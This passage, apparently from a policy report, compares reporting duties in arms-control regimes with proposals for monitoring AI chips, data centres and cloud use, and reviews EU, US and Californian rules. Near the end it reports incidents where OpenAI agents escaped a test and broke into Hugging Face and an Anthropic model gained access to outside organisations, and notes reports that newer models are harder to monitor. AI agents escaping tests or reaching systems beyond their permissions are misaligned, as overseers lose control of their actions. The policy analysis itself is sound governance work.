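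The British authority deals with about 350 companies, universities and other organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). That is about ten times the number of firms the Libya panel wrote to in 2023–24. In 2025, 66 organisations declared large-scale production of organic chemicals, nine declared Schedule 2 activities and one declared Schedule 1 activities. Another category, for smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, had 253 entries. The department met all its international deadlines that year.

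By the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 5,502 sites (OPCW, 2025). Most of the sites make organic chemicals that are not on any schedule.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 (3%) |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 (4%) |

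At this pace, inspectors would visit a Schedule 1 site every two or three years on average, but the paint chemical factory only about once every 32 years.

### Gaps in the chemical declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention's duties don't bind companies in a state that never passes the necessary law. By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 member states had reported a law to carry out the Convention, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The other 27 either had no law or had not told the OPCW about one. Only 130 of the reported laws (67% of all members) covered all the basic measures, which include penalties and reporting on trade in listed chemicals. All but one of the 193 states had set up a national authority, so at least 62 had an office to collect reports but no law covering all the basic measures.

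This matters less if those states have little chemical industry, which is probably true of many. But a government may not know what its companies make if it can't require them to report.

States supply this information about their laws themselves. The OPCW asked all of them for an update in March 2025, and 136 (70%) replied. It generally left the entries unchanged for states that didn't reply. Only nine of the 27 states with no reported law replied.

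States are fairly punctual with their industry declarations. By the end of March 2026, 101 states had filed declarations for activities in 2024, and 76 of them (75%) had met the deadline of 31 March 2025, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Eight of the 25 late declarations arrived within a week of the deadline, while Kuwait's was almost a year late. The on-time rate was nearly the same the year before (76 of 102), and 72 states met the 2026 deadline.

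These percentages leave out states that filed nothing. Some had nothing to declare, but the count does not separate them from states that ignored the duty. In the declarations for 2023, 124 states appeared as buyers or sellers of Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 states filed declarations, so at least 22 appeared only because a trading partner had reported them. They may have traded amounts too small to declare or failed to report.

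Each state must break down its imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals by country, as the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains. This allows reconciliation, or comparing independent records of the same goods to find gaps. But 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold in 2023 (70%) showed discrepancies, according to the OPCW.

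Many of these mismatches probably have innocent causes. If a cargo leaves one country in December and reaches another in January, the two governments may record it in different years. Customs offices can also classify the same mixture differently. But when most records disagree, a diverted cargo is hard to spot.

The records of Schedule 1 chemical transfers match much better. In 2023, both the sending and receiving countries reported 28 of the 29 transfers, and only the receiving country reported the other one. Such transfers are rare, and states must notify the OPCW before they take place.

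Inspectors also find mistakes in the declarations. The 200 industrial inspections in 2024 left no formal uncertainties, but 11 raised issues that needed further attention and 108 ended with a recommendation to add information to the declarations. Inspectors visited three more plants that didn't qualify for inspection, only because of errors in the declarations.

The system is weakest against a government that lies. In 2014, OPCW staff began trying to clarify Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, and they still had unanswered questions when the Syrian government fell in December 2024. Syria was hiding a military programme, but a government could falsify industry figures in the same way, because those also reach the OPCW through government officials.

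### Ozone, drug ingredients and Iraq

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has an even better reporting record. Its 198 parties must report each year how much of each controlled gas they produced, imported and exported, and in most years all or nearly all eventually do. It helped that a fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the gases, so governments knew whom to ask. Developing countries also get money to phase the gases out, which gives them a reason to keep good figures.

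Complete reporting did not prevent cheating. By 2010, countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that emissions had been rising again since about 2012, and in 2019 researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The illegal producers had not declared their output. Scientists detected the breach because they can measure the gas in the air far from its source, which is impossible for most goods.

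A 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking covers precursors, chemicals that traffickers use to make drugs but that often have lawful uses too. If an importing country asks, exporting countries must notify it before they ship the most tightly controlled precursors, so that its officials can check the buyer and stop the sale. More than 100 governments have asked for these notices. More than 160 have joined an online system for sending them, run by the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties. These figures don't show what share of shipments governments report.

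Traffickers can avoid the notices by choosing chemicals that are not on the list. In 2017 governments agreed to control two of the main ingredients of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Traffickers switched to closely related chemicals, and governments added three of those to the list only in 2022. Until then, an exporter could ship the substitutes without triggering any notice under the convention.

UN Security Council Resolution 1051 (1996) required both Iraq and exporting governments to tell inspectors about sales to Iraq of listed dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. If only one notice arrived, the inspectors knew that something was wrong. They could also visit the site where the goods were supposed to be. The reporting rate is not reliably known, because a shipment that neither side reported would be missing from the count.

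The checks in Iraq stopped when the inspectors left in December 1998. The inspectors returned in November 2002, and two months later they reported that Iraq had imported 380 rocket engines despite the arms embargo. Comparing notices could not have exposed the deal, because both the seller and the buyer wanted to hide it.

### Refused orders and declared exports

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, receives some trade information that is volunteered and some that is legally required. It began asking companies to pass on suspicious purchase enquiries after the world learned in 2004 that the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A maker of vacuum pumps, for example, might report that an unknown trading company had asked for pumps suitable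 for enriching uranium and wouldn't name the end user. If several manufacturers report the same buyer, the agency may recognise a secret purchasing effort that no single manufacturer could see.

Companies take part voluntarily, and the agency depends on governments to help it reach them. Nobody knows how many firms receive such enquiries without reporting them, so this programme's reporting rate can't be calculated either.

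The compulsory part comes from the Additional Protocol, an agreement in force in more than 140 states that gives the IAEA more information and access. These states must report their exports of listed nuclear equipment every three months and, if the agency asks, confirm what they received as imports. Governments can usually take the export figures from companies' export licences.

The declarations are better for reconciliation, because the IAEA can compare the two ends of a sale. But if the pump maker turns down the order, there is no export to declare, even though the refused order may be the best early sign of a secret programme. A buyer can also avoid a declaration by asking for pumps that fall just short of the listed specifications. Voluntary reports can cover both cases, so a legal duty to declare exports would not make the older programme unnecessary.

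A government can also stop reporting. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the International Atomic Energy Agency no longer received the declarations the protocol requires.

### How much of this is due to the law?

Ordinary companies probably file these reports mainly because the law in their own country requires it. That duty matters much less to whether a foreign or international body gets the information, which depends mostly on the company's government, or whether the information is accurate, which depends on someone checking it. We can't say precisely how much difference the duty makes in any of these systems, because nobody has asked the same companies the same questions before and after answering became compulsory.

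The British chemical figures come closest to showing the effect of compulsion. In 2004 the national authority began to collect data on smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and 281 organisations filed in the first year. Fewer would probably have volunteered figures on routine chemical use. But there is no voluntary reply rate for comparison, and no count of the organisations that should have filed and didn't.

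The published rates make compulsory reporting look better than it is. The 75% of chemical declarations that arrive on time isn't comparable with the Libya panel's 54% reply rate from companies, because the first figure leaves out states that never filed. The OPCW's survey of national laws is a better comparison, since it counts every state that was asked. Its response rate was 70%, while states other than Libya answered 54% of the Libya panel's letters. But a routine survey about legislation is much less awkward to answer than a letter about a suspected arms shipment.

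The Chinese case is the best evidence that a government's willingness matters more than a formal obligation. The legal assistance agreement bound both countries, yet only 15 of the 50 American requests (30%) produced any records. The Libya panel wrote to companies that had no duty to answer, and a larger share of its letters got replies, although some of those replies may have contained no records. The three banks had offered to hand over their records if the request came through the Chinese government, so with its approval they would probably have complied without a fine.

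The number of transactions also seems to make a large difference. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare trade in all three of its schedules of chemicals. Both sides reported 97% of Schedule 1 transfers, but only 30% of the larger Schedule 2 and 3 transfers were free of discrepancies. The advance notices for Schedule 1 probably help as well. There were only 29 Schedule 1 transfers in the year, so two or three more failures would have lowered the rate noticeably, but they would not have closed the gap.

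Inspections seem to do more for the quality of reports than for their number. When the pandemic disrupted travel, OPCW inspections in the UK fell from nine in 2019 to two in 2020. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the number of organisations reporting smaller amounts of scheduled chemicals barely changed, from 258 in 2020 to 260 in 2021. The number declaring large-scale organic production fell from 77 to 73, continuing a long decline. This suggests that the law kept most of them reporting through a year in which an inspection was very unlikely. It does not prove that they would go on filing without any checks, because companies may have expected the inspectors to return.

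## What could chip vendors, data-centre operators and cloud providers tell an AI monitor?

Chip vendors know how many AI chips they have sold and who first bought them. Data-centre operators know how many chips their buildings hold, or at least how much power the buildings use. Cloud providers know who rents chips and for how long. An AI monitor with all three sets of records could account for most of the world's AI chips and notice when a large batch was missing, but it would learn much less about what the chips were doing.

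### Why monitor chips?

Chips are easier to keep track of than AI models, which are files that can be copied, or better training methods, which can be sent by email. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why proposals for AI agreements focus on computing power. Training a large model takes physical sites that use a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. And the number of calculations in a training run is a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

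Few firms can make these chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI, which launched its database of chip owners with *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A monitor could cover most of that power with reports from these five companies, fewer than the six record-holders in the engine case.

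Chips differ in speed, so researchers usually count them in H100-equivalents. Nvidia, the largest vendor, makes the H100. A chip that can do twice as many calculations a second as an H100 counts as two.

Even a small share of the world's chips can matter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. They calculate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach that limit, which is about 280,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). If larger groups of chips were equally efficient, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days and 15,000 about 19 hours.

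### What each firm has on file

| Firm | Ordinary records | What they would show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Serial numbers, buyers, shipments, warranty claims, repairs | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Where chips went after a resale |
| Server maker or reseller | Chips received, servers built, stock, customers | The next buyer, and chips still in a warehouse | Later resales |
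| Data-centre operator | Equipment lists, electricity use, tenants | Which sites have chips, and roughly how many | What a tenant's chips are computing |
| Cloud provider | Customer accounts, payments, chip-hours, network traffic | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Who is behind a front company, or what the work is for |

A chip vendor often doesn't know who receives its chips after the server maker. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server manufacturers and distributors and counts a sale when the goods reach that first buyer. Nvidia does estimate what share ends up with its biggest customers, but for a small customer its records may contain only the reseller's name. The engine manufacturer had the same problem with Larkfield.

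A criminal case in the United States shows why the later records matter. Prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was sending it on to China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia's sales records might have led only to Supermicro, and Supermicro's only to the front company. According to the indictment, the front company had no capacity to store or use so many servers. A monitor that compared its orders with its data-centre space and power supply might have noticed the mismatch.

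Vendors sometimes learn more after a sale. When a customer sends in a chip for repair, the vendor learns who has it now, and perhaps where. Large orders can also trigger inspections. Nvidia staff carried out a mandatory inspection after one broker's $120 million order, to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. Smugglers have also prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other equipment, according to a news investigation cited in Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee. Serial numbers are therefore useful for matching honest records, but they don't prove that the right chip is present.

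An operator's electricity use gives a rough check on its chip count. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, added about 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024. Epoch AI calculates from this that each chip and its supporting equipment needed about 1,470 watts. A site whose computers use 10 megawatts might therefore have about 6,800 H100-generation chips. It might instead have about 4,800 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which would give it over three-quarters more computing power for the same electricity.

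Electricity use is also a poor guide to what a site is doing, because climate simulations and financial modelling can look like AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring produces this error. The building's owner may know little more than the monitor. Oracle, for example, leases data centres and fills them with its own equipment, so its landlords would know the tenant and the power supply but perhaps not the number of chips.

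Cloud providers have the best records of use because they charge for it. They log the type of chip, chip-hours, network connections and power draw, and Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring now. Researchers have also built software that recognises AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even with honest customers, most alarms could be false. If the software misclassified 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, and one job in 100 was AI training, only about 16% of the jobs it flagged would be training.

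If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 12 days, the provider can tell from the bill that this was enough computing for a run that the draft treaty would ban, but not whether the customer trained a new model or used an existing one to answer millions of questions. If the customer instead rents 250 chips from each of four providers, each provider bills for only 72,000 of the 288,000 chip-hours. A monitor with reports from all four could add them up if the customer used the same name each time.

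Customer records matter because many of the biggest users own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, according to Epoch AI, so a monitor would learn little about them from a list of Nvidia's buyers. Chinese companies can also generally rent American chips in other countries without breaking US export rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this computing power unless providers check who their customers are.

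### Where are the other 15,000?

In a hypothetical case, vendors report selling 100,000 H100s into a country, operators there declare 82,000, and owners report scrapping 3,000, which leaves 15,000 unexplained.

The monitor should next ask server makers and resellers for their stock lists, because the most likely innocent explanation for the gap is that some chips have been sold but not yet installed. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave took about three months to put newly sold chips into service in early 2025, and about five weeks by the end of the year. If the country buys 5,000 chips a month, a three-month delay would explain the entire gap of 15,000 chips, while a five-week delay would explain about 6,000.

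| Record the monitor checks | What it finds | Chips still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, declarations and scrap reports | The original gap | 15,000 |
| Resellers' and server makers' stock lists | 6,000 chips are waiting for installation | 9,000 |
| Server makers' export invoices | 2,000 chips left the country inside finished servers | 7,000 |
| Serial numbers in the sales reports | A vendor and a server maker both reported selling the same 3,000 chips | 4,000 |
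| Serial numbers in the declarations | A building's owner and its tenant both declared the same 4,000 chips | 8,000 |

Double counting can distort the gap between chips sold and chips declared. If two firms report the same sale, chips that never existed appear to be missing. If two firms declare the same chips, the total looks more complete than it is, and removing the duplicates widens the gap. Duplicates are harder to correct in chemical declarations because a tonne of solvent, unlike a chip, has no serial number.

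Inspectors now have only 8,000 chips left to investigate. If resellers' invoices show that 5,000 of them went to one small cloud company, inspectors know which firm to visit. The other 3,000 may be legal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers only groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, so 200 university departments could own 15 each without declaring any.

The 3,000 scrapped chips need checking as well, since an owner could write off working chips and sell them. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify that it has been destroyed.

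A real comparison of this kind involved Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. This leaves about 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for. Some may have gone to China, but under Epoch AI's model it is also possible that none did. Nvidia's sales and site visits revealed the gap but were not enough to establish what happened to the chips.

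Honest analysts can also count chips twice. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected its data after counting some of Oracle's chips under both "Oracle" and "Other". The mistake had raised its world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is more than its central estimate of all the chips smuggled to China.

### What outsiders can already estimate

Outsiders can already estimate who owns most AI chips, although no firm has a duty to report to them. Epoch AI uses vendors' revenue and average chip prices to estimate how many chips were sold, then divides them among owners based on Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and companies' spending on equipment. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range.

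Using this data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents (78%) to a named company. Another 1.1 million belonged to buyers in China, who are grouped together in the data, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. The chips are harder to locate than to match to an owner, and Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large data centres.

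The estimates are much more precise where a company publishes its own figures. CoreWeave disclosed its chip count and power capacity when it prepared to go public, and later published its capacity every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000. That range may be a little too narrow, because it assumes that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix of chips as everyone else. But the estimate implies 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported.

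A monitor cannot tell from a chip's owner which country the chip is in or who uses it. Epoch AI's ownership data leaves out location and counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. In September 2026 Epoch AI began to publish data on who uses the chips with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which covers five leading AI developers. Ownership figures also go out of date quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

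Satellites can help find data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But smaller sites are harder to recognise. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

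If all 15,000 of the invented country's missing chips were in one building, a satellite would probably reveal it, unless the owner had tried to hide it. The chips would be much harder to find if they were spread over 15 ordinary-looking buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect considerably more, but Koopmanschap and Barten had no access to information about their capabilities.

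### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have sent many there anyway. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

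Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents mentioned in indictments and news reports, reduced that number to allow for false claims and failed deliveries, and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000. The scaling relies on a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of diverted chips have been detected. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

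The two results are fairly close, but both are uncertain. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the alleged total, and most of the allegations had not been proved in court when Epoch AI published its report in April. A dealer could plausibly sell anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Epoch AI compares its result with two earlier estimates. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates both borrowed from the Center's, so the apparent consistency of the three is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

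With complete sales records from vendors, server makers and resellers, a monitor could count the chips that no operator had declared, without guessing what share of smugglers get caught. But the records alone wouldn't show whether a missing chip was in China, in a warehouse or scrapped.

### How soon could a registry work?

Most detailed proposals for AI agreements include a chip registry, a central list of chips with their owners and locations. Koopmanschap and Barten found a registry in seven of the eight proposals they compared, and the eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), also describes one. In that proposal, every advanced chip would get a cryptographic identifier at the factory, and the registry would record its owners, transfers, location and declared purpose. Auditors would compare these entries with usage logs, so they could spot a chip that belonged to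 one laboratory but was running in another region.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to submit a register of all covered chips, with the location, type and, where available, serial number of each. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. The notice matters because a country that buys 5,000 chips a month could receive 15,000 between two updates. With advance notice, the monitor would know to expect them.

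*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated that a chip registry and a data-centre registry could each be ready in less than a year, given political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in this estimate. They would prioritise the chip registry, because data centres are easier to disguise and most contain no AI chips. A registry of data centres of one megawatt or more, enough power for about 1,000 H100s, would have to cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites.

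| Source of information | How soon it could be ready | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Now | Ansari |
| Customs and trade data | Now | Ansari |
| Chip and data-centre registries | Under a year, with exceptional political will | Scher and Thiergart |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Soon, without new basic research | Ansari |
| Location checks by signal timing | Two to four years | Scher and Thiergart |
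| Counters on chips that record calculations | 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more to spread | Ansari |

Signal timing would make a registry harder to cheat. A server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari is more optimistic about a software version for existing chips than the table suggests, and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could extract a chip's secret key and use it to reply from another device.

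A registry would work best for new chips, because they come from so few factories. It could also cover a large share of total computing power quite quickly. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales tripled every year, the latest year's chips would make up about two-thirds of all the computing power ever sold. With slower growth, registered chips would take longer to overtake the older ones.

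Older chips would be the hardest for a monitor to trace. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments start locating existing stocks now, and warns that sales to many small buyers will make chips much harder to locate. It suggests limiting direct sales to such buyers and encouraging them to rent from cloud providers. The monitor would then have fewer owners to track, but would depend more on the cloud providers' customer records.

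A developer could not easily evade a good chip registry by splitting a training run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that a scattered network is less efficient than a single large site, so it needs more chips in total and is harder to assemble from unregistered ones. If registered chips had to report their location, a large group that suddenly stopped reporting would also attract attention. The argument depends on the registry covering most chips, because someone who already had a large unregistered stock could still use those chips.

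Even a complete registry would show only where the chips were and who owned them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate finding hidden chips from checking how known ones are used. They find that the technical methods for checking use still need substantial research. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner and would help with both tasks, because the technicians who install chips and the engineers who use them know things that sales records don't show.

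## Which reporting duties already apply to AI hardware and cloud firms?

The European Union can order AI model makers to answer questions, the United States collects details of chip exports, and China requires AI services and large electricity users to file reports. None of these rules produces the list of chips, owners and users that an AI monitor would need. The information also stays with the authority that collected it.

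### The EU's power to question model makers

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. It covers several kinds of company, including those that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission can ask these providers for the technical documents the Act requires them to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The company "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if they leave something out or get it wrong, whereas nobody bore that responsibility when law firms wrote to the Libya panel.

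The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, far more than the three Chinese banks faced for a year of contempt. The EU can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, so a one-line denial like those the North Korea panel received would be risky.

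The Act also has a scientific panel of independent experts, whose position is a little like that of a UN sanctions panel. The experts can't demand information themselves, but they can ask the Commission to do so, giving their reasons. A regulator therefore signs the order, rather than the investigator or a judge. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

These powers apply only to model makers. Google must answer questions about its Gemini models, but a chip vendor or data-centre operator that provides no model does not have to answer. The Commission can still learn something about hardware, because a model's technical documents must state how much computing power went into training it. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ calculations, or of learning that it will. That threshold is ten times the level at which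 the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training.

### What the Commission has asked since August

The EU AI Act's rules for model makers applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said beforehand that requests for information would then become mandatory, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model makers, sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers, describes the office's approach up to August as very cooperative.

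The AI Office titled these letters "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request and has to answer only if it receives a formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction, so a company that ignored one of the letters would apparently risk a fine.

On 1 September the Commission announced that it had written to more than 30 companies around the world, mostly about safety and copyright, but it did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). There seem to have been two sets of letters. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) passes on a report that the 30 or more companies received questions about copyright, while selected developers of the most advanced models received separate ones about security. The security letters asked:

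- how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model
- what access outside evaluators get, and what happens to their safety recommendations
- how developers monitor the use of a model after its release

Virkkunen said the Commission sent some developers no security letter because it had already been talking to them closely. Euractiv's original report, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, called the requests the first use of the new powers.

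The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

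OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their answers in early December and may open formal investigations in December or January. Two replies from two companies can't be compared with the Libya panel's 54%, and outsiders can't work out a reply rate for the other recipients because the Commission has not named them.

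The law may not have required these two companies to answer. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. A company might well answer anyway when the possible fine is so large and it expects to deal with the same regulator for years. But both companies had already disclosed a good deal voluntarily, so they might have answered without any threat.

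Checking companies' answers will be harder than getting them. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. The research group Pour Demain thinks the office needs at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

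The Commission can evaluate a model itself, and a 2026 regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets out how it can appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, Mätzler notes. A UN panel can also hear from insiders, but it has no power comparable to the Commission's power to evaluate models.

### Energy reports from European data centres

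The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres whose computing equipment can draw 500 kilowatts or more to report each year on their energy use, water use, waste heat and other measures of efficiency. By CoreWeave's figures, 500 kilowatts would power about 340 H100-generation chips, so the duty covers sites far too small to recognise by satellite. The directive exempts data centres used only for defence or civil protection.

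The reports go into an EU database, directly or through the member state. The first were due by 15 September 2024, and since 2025 they have been due by 15 May each year. The Commission publishes only totals and averages and keeps each site's figures confidential.

In the first round, a little over a third of the sites thought to be covered reported. The Libya panel gets a higher response rate from companies that have no duty to answer. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because nobody had a complete list of the data centres that should have reported, and many operators may not have known about the new rule. But the directive leaves penalties to each member state, and some had barely put the rule into national law when the first deadline arrived. The case suggests that a legal duty does little if companies don't expect anyone to enforce it.

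Even a full set of reports would give an AI monitor only part of what it needs. It would provide a useful list of buildings, but the form doesn't cover how many AI chips a site has or who rents them.

### American rules on chips and cloud customers

The main American records come from export controls. A company that wants to send advanced AI chips to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, and has to name the buyer, the end user and the quantity. Exporters also file the recipient and the value electronically before most shipments worth more than $2,500 leave for any country but Canada. Under a programme created in 2024, the bureau can approve foreign data centres in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment, but they have to report to the bureau twice a year.

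The bureau can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, so a company that lied about an order as large as the $120 million one Nvidia inspected could be fined $240 million. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

A chip sold and used inside the United States generates no export record. Even for exports, the bureau depends on what the exporter was told, which can be false. If prosecutors are right about the servers diverted from Supermicro, the paperwork named a front company as the buyer.

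Members of Congress have proposed bills to fill the second gap. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required exported AI chips to include a way to check their location. Vendors would also have had to promptly report to the bureau any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. This would have given the government information about a chip after its sale, which an export licence doesn't. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to foreign customers who use American chips over the internet. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it also needs the Senate's approval.

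The federal government briefly imposed a broader duty. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, including how they protected the models and the results of safety tests. The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ calculations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at the precision developers commonly used for training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start at 16 H100s, so the American rule would have left out almost everything the treaty is meant to cover.

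In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make these reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A binding reporting duty that depends on a president's order can end in a day, faster than a Security Council panel can lapse.

The Commerce Department also proposed, in January 2024, that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. A provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer who was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized this rule either when the 2023 order was revoked, although a 2021 order still provided a legal basis for the identity checks. Of the eight proposals for an international agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include reports on the use of computing power, but only two include identity checks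 on cloud customers.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, the same threshold as in Biden's order. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

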